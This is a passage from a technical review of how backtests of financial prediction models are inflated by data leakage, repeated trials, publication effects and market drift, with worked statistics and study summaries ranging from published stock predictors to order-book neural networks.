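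The 600-feature columns use a light penalty. Hindsight doubles the large model's average return, and without it the model earns about the same as the linear model with 15 predictors. With a heavy penalty and the bandwidth that had previously performed best, the large model earned 5.75% a month, slightly less than the linear model.

These returns are very high because the size of the positions is arbitrary. Coqueret and Laguerre object that the strategy's annual volatility exceeds 100%, but an investor could reduce it by holding smaller positions, without changing the Sharpe ratio. The strategy's highest Sharpe ratio over the full sample was about 0.3, compared with 0.44 for the market. A bandwidth close to 2 gave the highest Sharpe ratio in every period but one, so the original setting was less arbitrary than the returns suggest.

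Coqueret and Laguerre attribute the instability to changing coefficients, but chance could produce much of it. An average return of 3% a month and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.3 imply a monthly volatility of about 35%. A 15-year average then has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Among six such periods, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 6.5 points even if the market never changed. The actual gap, between 7.24% and 0.52%, is 6.7 points.

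They also estimate how the strategy would have done without drift, by generating artificial returns from the fitted coefficients and rescaling them to match the average and volatility of real returns. The strategy earned much more on these artificial returns. But they also lack random noise, so the comparison probably overstates how much drift reduced the strategy's earnings.

### Why old data are no longer unseen

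A walk-forward test on past data can show that a fixed procedure would have predicted returns using only the data available at each date. Such a result is good evidence against the simplest kind of overfitting, in which the coefficients fit only the training sample. The test can also compare methods fairly on the same months, and experiments with altered data can reveal how a method works.

However, economists designing a market-timing model today already know that momentum worked well before 1975, that the dividend yield was once a popular predictor and that stocks crashed in 2008. This knowledge can influence which predictors and training windows they consider, even if they never look at the test data while writing their code.

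The studies above contain several examples of hindsight. Some backtests begin before the predictors they use were published. Kelly and colleagues emphasised the 12-month window and a penalty of 1,000, which gave high Sharpe ratios over the full sample, but an investor in 1930 could not have known those results. Li and colleagues avoided choosing features by hand but still used algorithms and computers that investors in the 1980s did not have. Critics also know the history and can choose benchmarks or subperiods that make a model look worse.

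Repeating a test on the same years does not solve this problem. Most of the market-timing studies use the same monthly returns and 15 predictors, so their agreement shows that the calculations are reproducible but does not show that the pattern will continue.

The large model's information ratio was about 0.3, which over 90 years of returns gives a t-statistic of 2.9. If the true ratio is now 0.2, roughly what the weaker second half of the sample suggests, the expected t-statistic would reach 2 only after about 100 years of new returns.

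## How leakage and repeated trials make validation results too good

A validation score can be too high even if the market never changes. The model may have trained on information from the validation period, a problem called leakage. Or the researcher may have tried so many models that one of them was likely to do well by luck.

### Overlapping returns

Suppose a model predicts the return over the next 20 trading days, with one example per day. The target for Monday 3 March 2025 is the return from that day's close to the close on 31 March. The target for 4 March runs to the close on 1 April. The two returns share 19 of their 20 days, so they have a correlation of 0.95 even if daily returns are independent of each other.

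If the researcher shuffles the examples and withholds 20% for validation, 96% of the validation examples will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Features such as the past year's return barely change overnight, so a flexible model can use them to find training examples from almost the same date and repeat their returns, which requires no forecasting skill. Copying the return of one neighbouring day would give an R² of about 90% even on pure noise.

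Splitting the data in time order limits the overlap between training and validation returns to examples near the boundary. If the training examples run to the end of 2021 and validation starts in January 2022, the last 19 training returns still overlap with validation returns.

### Purging and embargo

The usual remedy is to delete training examples close to the validation period. This matters most in blocked cross-validation, where each block of consecutive dates serves as the validation set in turn and the model trains on the rest, including later dates. Suppose there are 1,000 days of data and days 401–600 are the validation block:

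1. Find the days that the block's returns cover. With 20-day returns, these are days 402–620.
2. Purge the training set by deleting every example whose own return covers any of those days. This removes days 382–400 and 601–619.
3. Add an embargo by deleting more examples after the block, such as days 620–669. Their features may still reflect what happened during the block, and prices may react to it with a delay.
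4. Train on days 1–381 and 670–1,000, calculate the score on the block, and repeat with the next block.

The embargo applies only after the block because features from earlier dates cannot contain anything that happened in it.

These steps leave several problems unsolved. A 50-day embargo is too short for a feature calculated from a year of past data. The model still trains on days 670–1,000, which may contain a relation that nobody could have known about on day 401. Deleting examples near the boundary also does not fix features that contain future information throughout the sample.

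### Data from the future

Scaling can easily create such a feature. Researchers usually subtract a feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, and *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) lists calculating these over the full sample as a common form of leakage. A price far below its full-period average probably rises later, because that average includes later prices. Across many random walks of 2,500 days each, the gap between the price and its full-period average would explain about 1.2% of the variance of 20-day price changes, even though these changes are unpredictable. Calculating the average and standard deviation from only the data available at each date removes the problem.

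Revised figures can also leak later information into a model's data. A company may publish its accounts for the quarter ending 31 December in mid-February and correct them a year later. If a database stores the corrected profit under 31 December, the model receives a number that investors did not have until more than a year after that date. A point-in-time database avoids this by recording when each version became public.

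Even a few minutes of leakage can matter with news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline about better-than-expected earnings or a raised forecast, and bets against it after a headline about worse-than-expected earnings or a lowered forecast. Matching headlines to 2026 prices by calendar date let the rule trade at the 16:00 close on a headline published at 16:05, and it earned 0.32% per trade. When the rule had to wait for the first market opening after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

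Leaving out delisted companies inflates returns too. If 5 companies out of 100 go bankrupt and the others return 10%, the average return is 4.5%, but a database of survivors shows 10%. This error most inflates the results of models that buy stocks after large falls, because the database omits the falls that ended in bankruptcy.

Choosing today's largest companies creates the same bias. Wang's list of 56 large US stocks is an example. Holding them in equal amounts would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In 2026 the same stocks returned 11.4% and the fund 12.1%. Equal weighting may explain part of the 2020 gap, but an investor at the time could not have known which companies would be on the list.

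Some leaks are easier to find by experiment than by reading the code. Wang replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen date with random ones and checks that the model's inputs up to that date do not change. The check caught all 48 leaks Wang had planted, but only when the chosen dates fell on days when the model made a decision. With dates at fixed points in the sample, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. It also cannot detect missing companies or revised figures, because those errors are already in the data before the chosen date.

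Nikolopoulos runs the whole workflow, from preparing the features to choosing the model, on artificial returns that nobody can predict. If the workflow keeps producing significant profits in walk-forward tests, it contains an error.

### Cross-validation or walk-forward testing?

*A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes* (Schnaubelt, 2019) compared the accuracy of shuffled cross-validation and time-ordered schemes on data that change slowly. Each simulated series had 10,000 observations, and each value depended on up to five earlier ones. Schnaubelt trained a model on the first 80% of a series and measured its error on the last 20%. Each scheme estimated that error using only the first 80%.

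The table shows the typical size of the mistake in percentage points of R², calculated from linear regression results over 1,000 simulations. The rolling-origin scheme trains the model on data up to some date, validates it on all the remaining data, then moves the date forward and repeats.

| What changes over time | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Expanding window | Rolling origin | Last 30% only |
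|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Coefficients jump at random | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Average value drifts | 15.2 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Volatility jumps | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Cross-validation was more accurate than time-ordered schemes when nothing changed, when only volatility changed, and when old conditions returned. It was less accurate when the coefficients moved permanently away from their old values.

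The best scheme also depended on how much the coefficients shrank. When they shrank by less than about 6% in total, most schemes did about equally well. Between 6% and 18%, time-ordered schemes with several splits did best, and above 18%, validating only on the most recent data did best. With a 10% decline but fewer than 2,000 observations, cross-validation did best, because the other schemes had too little training data. The simulated series were much more predictable than returns, so a shortage of data would probably matter more for returns.

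Schnaubelt also predicted which S&P 500 stocks would beat the median stock each day, using five-year samples from 1990–2015. Every validation scheme underestimated the error on later data. For random forests, shuffled cross-validation underestimated the error rate by 0.89 percentage points on average, and the rolling-origin scheme by 0.17. Models for this task are typically right about 54% of the time, or 4 points better than guessing, so 0.89 points is more than a fifth of their advantage.

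In *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*, Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) instead favour combinatorial purged cross-validation, which divides the history into blocks and withholds every possible combination of a few blocks, with purging and an embargo each time. Withholding two of six blocks gives 15 splits, and the researcher can join their test results into five complete backtests, compared with only one from walk-forward testing. In simulated markets with price jumps, changing volatility and switches between regimes, the combinatorial method was the best at avoiding false discoveries, and walk-forward testing did especially badly.

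Schnaubelt measures how accurately a validation scheme estimates a model's error in the next period, while Arian and colleagues measure how often a scheme leads a researcher to choose a worthless strategy. Combinatorial cross-validation tests models on many combinations of dates, so the choice depends less on one lucky period. But if a relation has permanently disappeared, most of those combinations still include years when it held. A researcher could therefore use combinatorial cross-validation to compare models, then test the chosen one on a later period to check whether it still works.

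### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Even with clean data, the best of many results is partly luck. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured annual ratio over $y$ years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, or 0.45 over five years.

Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The probability that all $N$ independent strategies score less than $z$ standard deviations above zero is $\Phi(z)^N$. With 100 strategies this equals one half at $z = 2.46$, so the best one usually scores about two and a half standard deviations above zero. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected best Sharpe ratio:

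$$E[\max] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right],$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant and $e \approx 2.718$. For 100 strategies and five years, this gives (0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680) / 2.236, or about 1.13. The expected Sharpe ratio of the winner on new data is still zero.

| Independent strategies tried | Expected best, 1 year | Expected best, 5 years | Expected best, 20 years |
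|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.86 |

The expected best Sharpe ratio rises slowly with the number of trials, but much of the increase comes from the first few dozen. With five years of data, the expected best ratio among 45 independent strategies is 1, and the chance that at least one strategy reaches 1 is about 44%. At 100 strategies, that chance is 72%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they warn that anyone who tries more than 45 strategies is almost guaranteed to find one with a ratio of 1.

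Trials are rarely independent, since researchers often test small variations on one idea. If each pair of the 100 strategies has a correlation of 0.5, the expected best ratio over five years falls from 1.13 to about 0.8. Nikolopoulos estimates the effective number of trials by dividing $N^2$ by the sum of the squared entries in the correlation matrix. Here this gives fewer than four trials, which would imply an expected best ratio below 0.5 instead of about 0.8. The method can therefore greatly underestimate the effective number of trials, and Nikolopoulos acknowledges that it does not suit every pattern of correlations.

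When a researcher takes features from published studies, other people's trials count too. According to the course notes *Backtesting and Validation*, one survey found roughly 316 proposed predictors of stock returns in leading finance journals from 1967 to 2014. Almost all had passed a test designed for a single hypothesis.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, adjust a strategy's result for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The formula is

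$$\mathrm{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,\widehat{SR}+\frac{k-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right).$$

Here $\widehat{SR}$ is the measured Sharpe ratio per period (per day for daily returns), $T$ is the number of returns, $s$ is their skewness and $k$ is their kurtosis, which equals 3 for a normal distribution. The benchmark $SR_0$ is the expected highest Sharpe ratio among $N$ worthless strategies. The earlier approximation gives this value if the measured standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials replaces $1/\sqrt{y}$.

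Suppose the best of 100 independent strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns, and the strategies' ratios vary only as much as chance would produce. The formula would give 99.96% if that strategy had been the only one tried. With 100 trials it gives 79%, below the usual threshold of 95%. Changing the skewness to −1 and the kurtosis to 10 lowers the result only to 78%, so in this example the number of trials matters far more than the shape of the return distribution.

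The 79% comes from testing whether the strategy's true ratio is above 1.13, a much higher threshold than zero. It is not the probability that the strategy has skill. The best of 100 worthless strategies would reach 1.5 only about 4% of the time, so a strategy can fail this test even when luck is an unlikely explanation for its result.

*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) proposes a correction that reduces the reported Sharpe ratio. One simple version multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, then finds the Sharpe ratio that would give this new p-value in a single test. In the example, this reduces a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 to about 0.8.

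All these corrections require counting every trial, including abandoned ones. They also assume the returns are free of leakage, and they do not predict whether the market will change.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach checks whether strategies that did best on some dates also did well on others. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define this probability, or PBO, as the chance that the strategy with the best in-sample result ranks below the median out of sample. They estimate it as follows:

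1. Put the returns of all the strategies in a table, with one row per date and one column per strategy.
2. Divide the rows into an even number of equal blocks of consecutive dates. A software implementation, fynance's *pbo*, uses 16 by default.
3. Choose half of the blocks as in-sample data and use the other half as out-of-sample data.
4. Find the strategy with the best in-sample Sharpe ratio and record its rank on the other half.
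5. Repeat for every possible choice of blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
6. Calculate how often the winner ranked below the median.

If the strategies are independent and worthless, the expected PBO is about 50%. A common convention is to accept a strategy only if its PBO is below 5%.

The PBO compares strategies only with each other. If every strategy is equally good, the PBO is about 50%, although choosing any of them would be harmless. Adding bad strategies to the table can lower the PBO, because the winner then beats the median easily. The method also ignores the order of the blocks, so it can pair in-sample data from 2020 with out-of-sample data from 2010. It tests only the choice between strategies. If their coefficients were fitted on the same dates as the returns in the table, all of them may look good in both halves.

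Bailey and colleagues prefer this method to a single holdout, partly because a holdout result does not account for how many strategies the researcher tried. But Nikolopoulos proves that if returns are unpredictable and the researcher chooses a strategy using only earlier data, the strategy's test statistic in a separate later period does not grow with the number of strategies tried. The first holdout result is therefore unbiased, provided the researcher did not already know how the market behaved in those years. If the researcher sees a poor score, changes the model and tests it again on the same data, the holdout becomes another validation set.

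### Choosing an epoch, a seed and a penalty

A single neural network project can involve thousands of trials. A researcher who tries 10 penalties with 20 random seeds each (the seed sets the network's initial weights) and measures validation loss after each of 50 epochs can choose the lowest of 10,000 validation losses.

Suppose the researcher trains 20 networks that have learned only noise, and the variance of each one's forecasts is 0.1% of the variance of returns. Each network has a true R² of −0.1%. On 1,000 independent validation returns, chance moves the measured R² by about 0.2 percentage points in either direction. If the networks' forecasts are unrelated, the best validation R² among the 20 is expected to be about 0.27%. That is more than twice the 0.11% expected from the best ridge regression in the running example, which has real skill. On the next 1,000 returns, the chosen network's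 expected R² is −0.1%.

Networks trained on the same data usually make similar forecasts, which reduces the effect. If their validation errors have a correlation of 0.8, the expected best R² is about 0.07%. Models from neighbouring epochs or with similar penalties are even more alike, so 50 epochs may count as only a few independent trials.

Averaging the forecasts from all the seeds avoids having to choose one and cancels some of the noise. If the 20 networks' forecasts are unrelated, their average has a true R² of about −0.005%. The researcher still needs a separate test period for the final score, because the choice of penalty and epoch biases the best validation loss.

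Wang measured how much returns can vary with the random seed for trading agents, which are language models that decide what to buy and sell. Returns from two runs of the same model in the same period differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. If the returns are roughly normally distributed, someone who ran ten seeds and reported the best would overstate the typical return by about 7 percentage points.

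### Models that have seen the test years

Pretrained models can leak information even when the researcher splits the data correctly. A language model's training data may include news articles about a stock's rise in 2022, and a network pretrained on a large collection of time series may have been trained on the stock's prices. A small supervised model has the same problem if one of its features is a language model's rating of old headlines.

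Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69. The correlation was 0.25 for periods after the model's training cutoff, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55.

This memory did not clearly produce profits. Six language models were tested in 91 simulated runs covering 2020, 2022 and 2026, with real company names shown in some runs and hidden in others. No run earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. However, the unexplained return in a single run had a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so a moderate benefit from memory could have gone unnoticed.

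The 2025 benchmark DeepFund avoids the problem by testing only on dates after the training cutoff. But each new model shortens the available test period, as *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out. Its simulation instead hides the identities of the stocks by replacing stock codes and dates with aliases. Language models then trade the members of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, using only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them.

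The model Step-3.5-Flash ran both with real stock codes and with aliases in their place. With the real codes, its explanation for one purchase called the company a "liquor leader", a description it could not have derived from prices. With aliases, its explanations referred only to figures such as recent returns and volatility. In another test, without any market data, it still traded when given real codes but held cash when given aliases.

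Replacing real codes and dates with aliases changed the model's reasons more than its results. When the model could look up market data, its median return over the test periods was −2.11% with the real codes and dates and −1.83% with aliases. Zhu and colleagues ran this full comparison on only one model, so others may depend more on memory.

They also tested whether ten language models could identify 200 combinations of stock and date from the data disguised with aliases. The most successful model included the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

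In the main test, ten language models traded with aliases from January 2024 to April 2026. Their returns ranged from −24% to 85%, while the index returned 37%. After removing the effects of the market and of styles such as momentum, Zhu and colleagues found that nine models had lost money through their choice of stocks and the tenth had gained 0.2%.

The study also includes 18 supervised models trained on data up to 2022, with 2023 for validation. They could not have memorised the test years, but picking the best of them after the test still biases its result upward. The best model returned 87% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, while the eight models in the main results averaged about 1.3. Over 27 months a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.7, so the best of 18 equally skilled models could easily have reached 2 by chance.

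## How models and strategies did on data gathered later

Returns that arrive after a strategy is finished cannot have influenced its design. Researchers have used such returns to check published predictors, strategies sold by investment banks, entries in trading contests and models that predict price moves a few seconds ahead. Performance usually falls, often by half or more, but not always to zero.

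### Published predictors

A predictor's past returns may overstate its future returns because luck raised them in the original data, and because traders later learn about the predictor and trade on it. The effect of luck ends with the study's sample, but traders mostly learn about the predictor when the study is published, several years later. McLean and Pontiff (2016) use this delay to separate the two effects in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*

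In "Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?", McLean and Pontiff collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio by buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They then compared the portfolio's returns over three periods, using data up to 2013.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Decline |
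|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor's later returns with its earlier ones, so they differ slightly from declines calculated from the averages.

McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on statistical bias, which includes luck and selective reporting. The true bias could be smaller because some traders read early drafts and act on them before publication. The remaining 32 percentage points are therefore a lower limit on the effect of publication.

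The 26% upper limit on statistical bias may be too low. Such bias should lower returns immediately, but in the first 12 months after the original samples ended, returns were about as high as before. One possible reason is that authors and journal referees had already seen those months, and a study might never have been published if its predictor had failed in them. The estimates also depend on which predictors the study includes. In a 2013 draft with 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated the two declines at about 10% and 35%, and the first was not statistically different from zero.

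Other evidence also supports the view that traders responded to publication. Trading volume rose afterwards in the stocks that the portfolios held, and short sellers, who profit when a price falls, concentrated more on the stocks with low predicted returns. The portfolios' returns also became more correlated with those of other published predictors, as one would expect if the same funds were trading on all of them. When McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month, returns were still 53% lower after publication, so a general decline in predictability does not explain the result.

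If the true values of all of a model's coefficients shrank by 58% after training, the model would do worse than the zero forecast even with unlimited training data, because the true values would be less than half their original size. A portfolio based on the model's forecasts would still earn 42% of its former return before trading costs.

### How much of the decline is overfitting?

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, put more weight on overfitting. They rebuilt 72 published predictors and kept the 60 with a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 in the original sample. After publication, the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% on average. They then looked for characteristics known at publication that could have predicted which ratios would fall most.

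The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation, with each later year adding about five percentage points to the fall. Measures of overfitting explained another 15%. These included the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor and two measures of how much its original Sharpe ratio depended on a few stocks or observations. Measures of how easily traders could exploit the predictor, such as the size of the companies involved, added almost nothing. The t-statistic in the original sample also predicted the later fall only weakly.

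This doesn't show that traders had little effect. Predictors published later may have declined more because researchers had searched the same data for longer, or because hedge funds had become quicker to act on new studies. The year of publication could reflect both, so it may capture some of the traders' effect.

Testing predictors in other countries is a separate check on overfitting, because a pattern that arose by chance in US data should not recur in Japan. Falck and colleagues found that the predictors' Sharpe ratios were about 90% lower in foreign markets, but much of this gap came from the smaller number of stocks. A portfolio's Sharpe ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of stocks, because more of the noise in individual stocks cancels out. Going from 3,000 stocks to 500 would cut the ratio by 59% even if the predictor worked equally well. After adjusting for this,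 they found declines of 25% to 50%.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) studied 153 predictors in 93 countries and found that most replicate, according to Liu's (2026) summary in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*. The strongest predictors weakened after publication, but the decline was consistent with investors gradually learning the true return.

Some weakening is normal even for a real predictor, because a high estimate usually includes some luck. Suppose true monthly returns vary across predictors around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 points. The best guess for the true return of a predictor with an estimated return of 0.6% is then about 0.42%, or 30% below the published figure. An earlier version of the work by Jensen and colleagues shrinks the original estimates in this way, and Falck and colleagues note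 that this reduces the later shortfall.

The high replication rate is compatible with the large declines in the other two studies, because a predictor replicates if its return is still reliably above zero, even if that return has halved. McLean and Pontiff also reject the hypothesis that returns disappear completely after publication.

### Strategies sold by banks

Investment banks sell products that follow fixed trading rules, such as buying currencies with high interest rates and selling those with low ones. The bank backtests the rules before launch. They are usually simpler than a machine-learning model, and people, not a training algorithm, choose them. But a bank that tries many versions and sells the one with the best backtest can overfit in the same way.

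Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) compared backtests with live results for 215 alternative beta strategies. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio fell by about three quarters, from 1.20 in the backtests to 0.31 after launch, as LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio after launch.

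Testing many versions of a strategy and choosing the best could explain a fall of this size, even if the market didn't change. If a bank tested about 300 independent versions, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, the best would be expected to have a measured ratio of about 1.20 over 10.7 years. Banks don't disclose how many versions they tried.

The effect of complexity also suggests overfitting, since more parameters give a designer more versions to choose from. Strategies with the most rules, filters and parameters lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones, according to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018). Falck and colleagues similarly found that predictors with longer formulas declined more.

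Market changes probably contributed too, since many of the strategies went live shortly before or during the 2008 financial crisis. When Suhonen and colleagues compared only the three years before launch with the three years after, the median fall was still 62%. Some of these shorter windows include the crisis, although MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) argues that they avoid it. 2005 to 2009 saw 96 of the launches, and the three years after a launch in 2006, for example, include 2008.

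Some of the strategies kept part of their value. Suhonen and colleagues examined four types in more detail and measured the return that market exposure didn't explain. This return fell by about half after launch, but it remained significantly above zero for every type except buying cheap stocks. In the backtests, the strategies that bought cheap stocks rose and fell with cheap stocks in general, but in live trading they no longer did so reliably.

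A later study by Suhonen and Lennkh covers 349 strategies from 2008 to 2017, including ones that banks had withdrawn. According to LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live*, a portfolio of all of them had a Sharpe ratio of 0.88, far above the median for a single strategy in the earlier study, partly because gains in some strategies offset losses in others. But the portfolio's return above cash was only 0.80% a year before costs, so modest fees could have eliminated it. The equity strategies alone had a Sharpe ratio of 0.21.

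### Launching after a good year

Liu follows a much larger group, 1,726 bank strategies, through 2025 and rescales their returns to a volatility of 10% a year to make them comparable. The average return fell from 4.1% in the 12 months before launch to 1.0% in the 12 months after. Trading costs do not explain the fall, because both figures exclude them.

A strategy's return before launch was a weak predictor of its return afterwards. An extra percentage point in the year before launch was associated with only 0.14 points more in the first live year. This fell to 0.03 points when Liu measured live returns relative to similar strategies, for example by comparing a momentum strategy with other momentum strategies. The backtest therefore mostly reflected how well that type of strategy had been doing, rather than which product was better.

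The timing of launches affected the results. Liu grouped strategies by how well others of the same type had performed in the year before launch, relative to their long-run average. Returns rose by about 0.8 percentage points after launch for strategies whose type had done worst by this measure, and fell by 3.5 to 4.5 points for those whose type had done best. If banks tend to introduce momentum products after momentum has done well, returns on those products will fall after launch even if the products are not overfitted and the long-run return to momentum has not changed.

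Liu uses this result to discount backtests, subtracting about five percentage points from the expected return for each standard deviation that recent conditions are above their average. This discount looks too large. In a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the rule implies a 14-point difference in expected return between them, while the measured difference was about five points.

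### Algorithms from trading platforms

The website Quantopian let the public write trading algorithms and test them on past data. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with their results on at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of its backtest, as overfitting through repeated trials would predict.

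The relation is weak partly because the test periods are short. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even the true ratios would explain only about 11% of the variation in the measured ones.

Wiecki and colleagues also trained machine-learning models to predict later performance from many features of the backtests, including volatility and the largest loss. The models explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms withheld from training. This result is more hopeful, but the withheld algorithms traded in much the same market conditions as the others, so the models may partly have learned which styles of trading did well in those months.

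Quantiacs, a similar platform, ran contests in which participants wrote programs to trade 88 futures contracts. Each contest lasted about three months, during which nobody could change their program. Trades were simulated at real prices, and the results included estimated trading costs. The three best participants in each contest received between $500,000 and $1 million to manage and kept a tenth of any profits.

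Guecioueur (2023), in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, analyses 12 of these contests, held between 2014 and 2019.

| Sharpe ratio of the median participant | Lowest contest | Highest contest |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| Live contest | −1.21 | 1.00 |

The median participant had a positive live Sharpe ratio in only a third of the contests. The top tenth of participants had positive ratios in every contest, and in ten contests their ratios exceeded 1.4. This is weak evidence of skill, since a Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2. If nobody had skill and all the programs traded independently, the top tenth would have ratios above about 2.6. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles would be about 2.7, and the actual gap was typically between 2 and 3.

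Comparing the same people over time gives better evidence. Guecioueur finds that participants did better as they gained experience, both in backtests and in live contests. Before the eighth contest, Quantiacs added economic indicators, nearly doubling the number of available variables. Inexperienced participants did not benefit, and their programs responded more to familiar indicators, such as unemployment, than to those that predicted returns. Experienced participants with access to the new data had Sharpe ratios more than 2 higher than similarly experienced participants in earlier contests. Different market conditions may explain some of this very large gain, since there were only five contests after the change.

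### Predicting the next few seconds

Predictions over a few seconds draw on far more data and a stronger signal than monthly forecasts do. They rely on the limit order book, an exchange's list of waiting orders to buy and sell a stock at each price. If buyers are waiting for 10,000 shares at $50.00 and sellers are offering only 500 at $50.02, the price is more likely to rise than fall. Most models forecast whether the mid-price, here $50.01, will rise, fall or stay about the same.

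Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018), in *DeepLOB*, trained a neural network on order books for five large companies in London. Their data covered almost all of 2017 and included more than 134 million updates. They trained the network on the first six months, validated it on the next three and tested it on the last three.

| Forecast horizon | Approximate time | Accuracy, same five companies | Accuracy, five other companies |
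|---|---|---|---|
| 20 updates | 4 seconds | 70.2% | 68.6% |
| 50 updates | 10 seconds | 63.9% | 63.4% |
| 100 updates | 19 seconds | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Accuracy stayed fairly steady over the three test months and was almost as high for companies that weren't in the training data. The network had about 60,000 parameters and tens of millions of training examples, so it was much less able to fit noise than a model of monthly returns.

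The definition of a price move makes these figures look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues compare the average of the next mid-prices with the average of the previous ones. If the price has just risen, it is already above the earlier average, so part of the move being predicted has already happened. Even if prices followed a random walk and the three outcomes were equally common, someone who knew only the recent prices could be right about 59% of the time. Most of the network's accuracy at 100 updates may therefore come from price changes that had already happened.

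Zhang and colleagues also ran a trading simulation, which gives better evidence that the network predicted something new. The simulated trades made statistically significant profits on the stocks tested, but the simulation assumed trading at the mid-price and ignored fees. In the example above, a trader who buys immediately pays $50.02 and can sell immediately only at $50.00, so trading this way on a correct forecast of a one-cent rise would lose money.

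### Rerunning order-book models on newer data

Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023), in *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*, reran 15 models, including DeepLOB, in a benchmark called LOBCAST. They first used a standard public dataset of five Finnish companies over ten trading days in June 2010, then data on six US Nasdaq companies over ten trading days in July 2021 and ten in February 2022. They measured price moves from the current price, which avoids the overlap in DeepLOB's London test.

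The table shows F1 scores, which combine how often a model is right when it forecasts an outcome with the share of actual cases it finds. A perfect score is 100%.

| Model | Finland 2010, as published | Finland 2010, rerun | US 2021 | US 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BINCTABL | 80.1% | 82.6% | 61.2% | 59.2% |
| DeepLOB | 78.9% | 71.4% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| TransLOB | 87.3% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 50.4% |
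| Simple neural network (MLP) | 51.8% | 48.0% | 55.5% | 53.1% |

When Prata and colleagues tested TransLOB, it scored 28 percentage points below the 87.3% its designers had reported on the same dataset, so a change in the market can't explain the drop. Missing code or settings might explain it, since Prata and colleagues had to rebuild some of the models, and about half of the runs in their search for good settings failed to learn anything useful.

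Prata and colleagues retrained every model for each new period, using six days for training, two for validation and two for testing, so the lower scores on US data do not measure how quickly a trained model goes out of date. The exchange and the companies changed along with the dates. They point out that Nasdaq is a more liquid and efficient market, which could make its prices harder to predict in any year.

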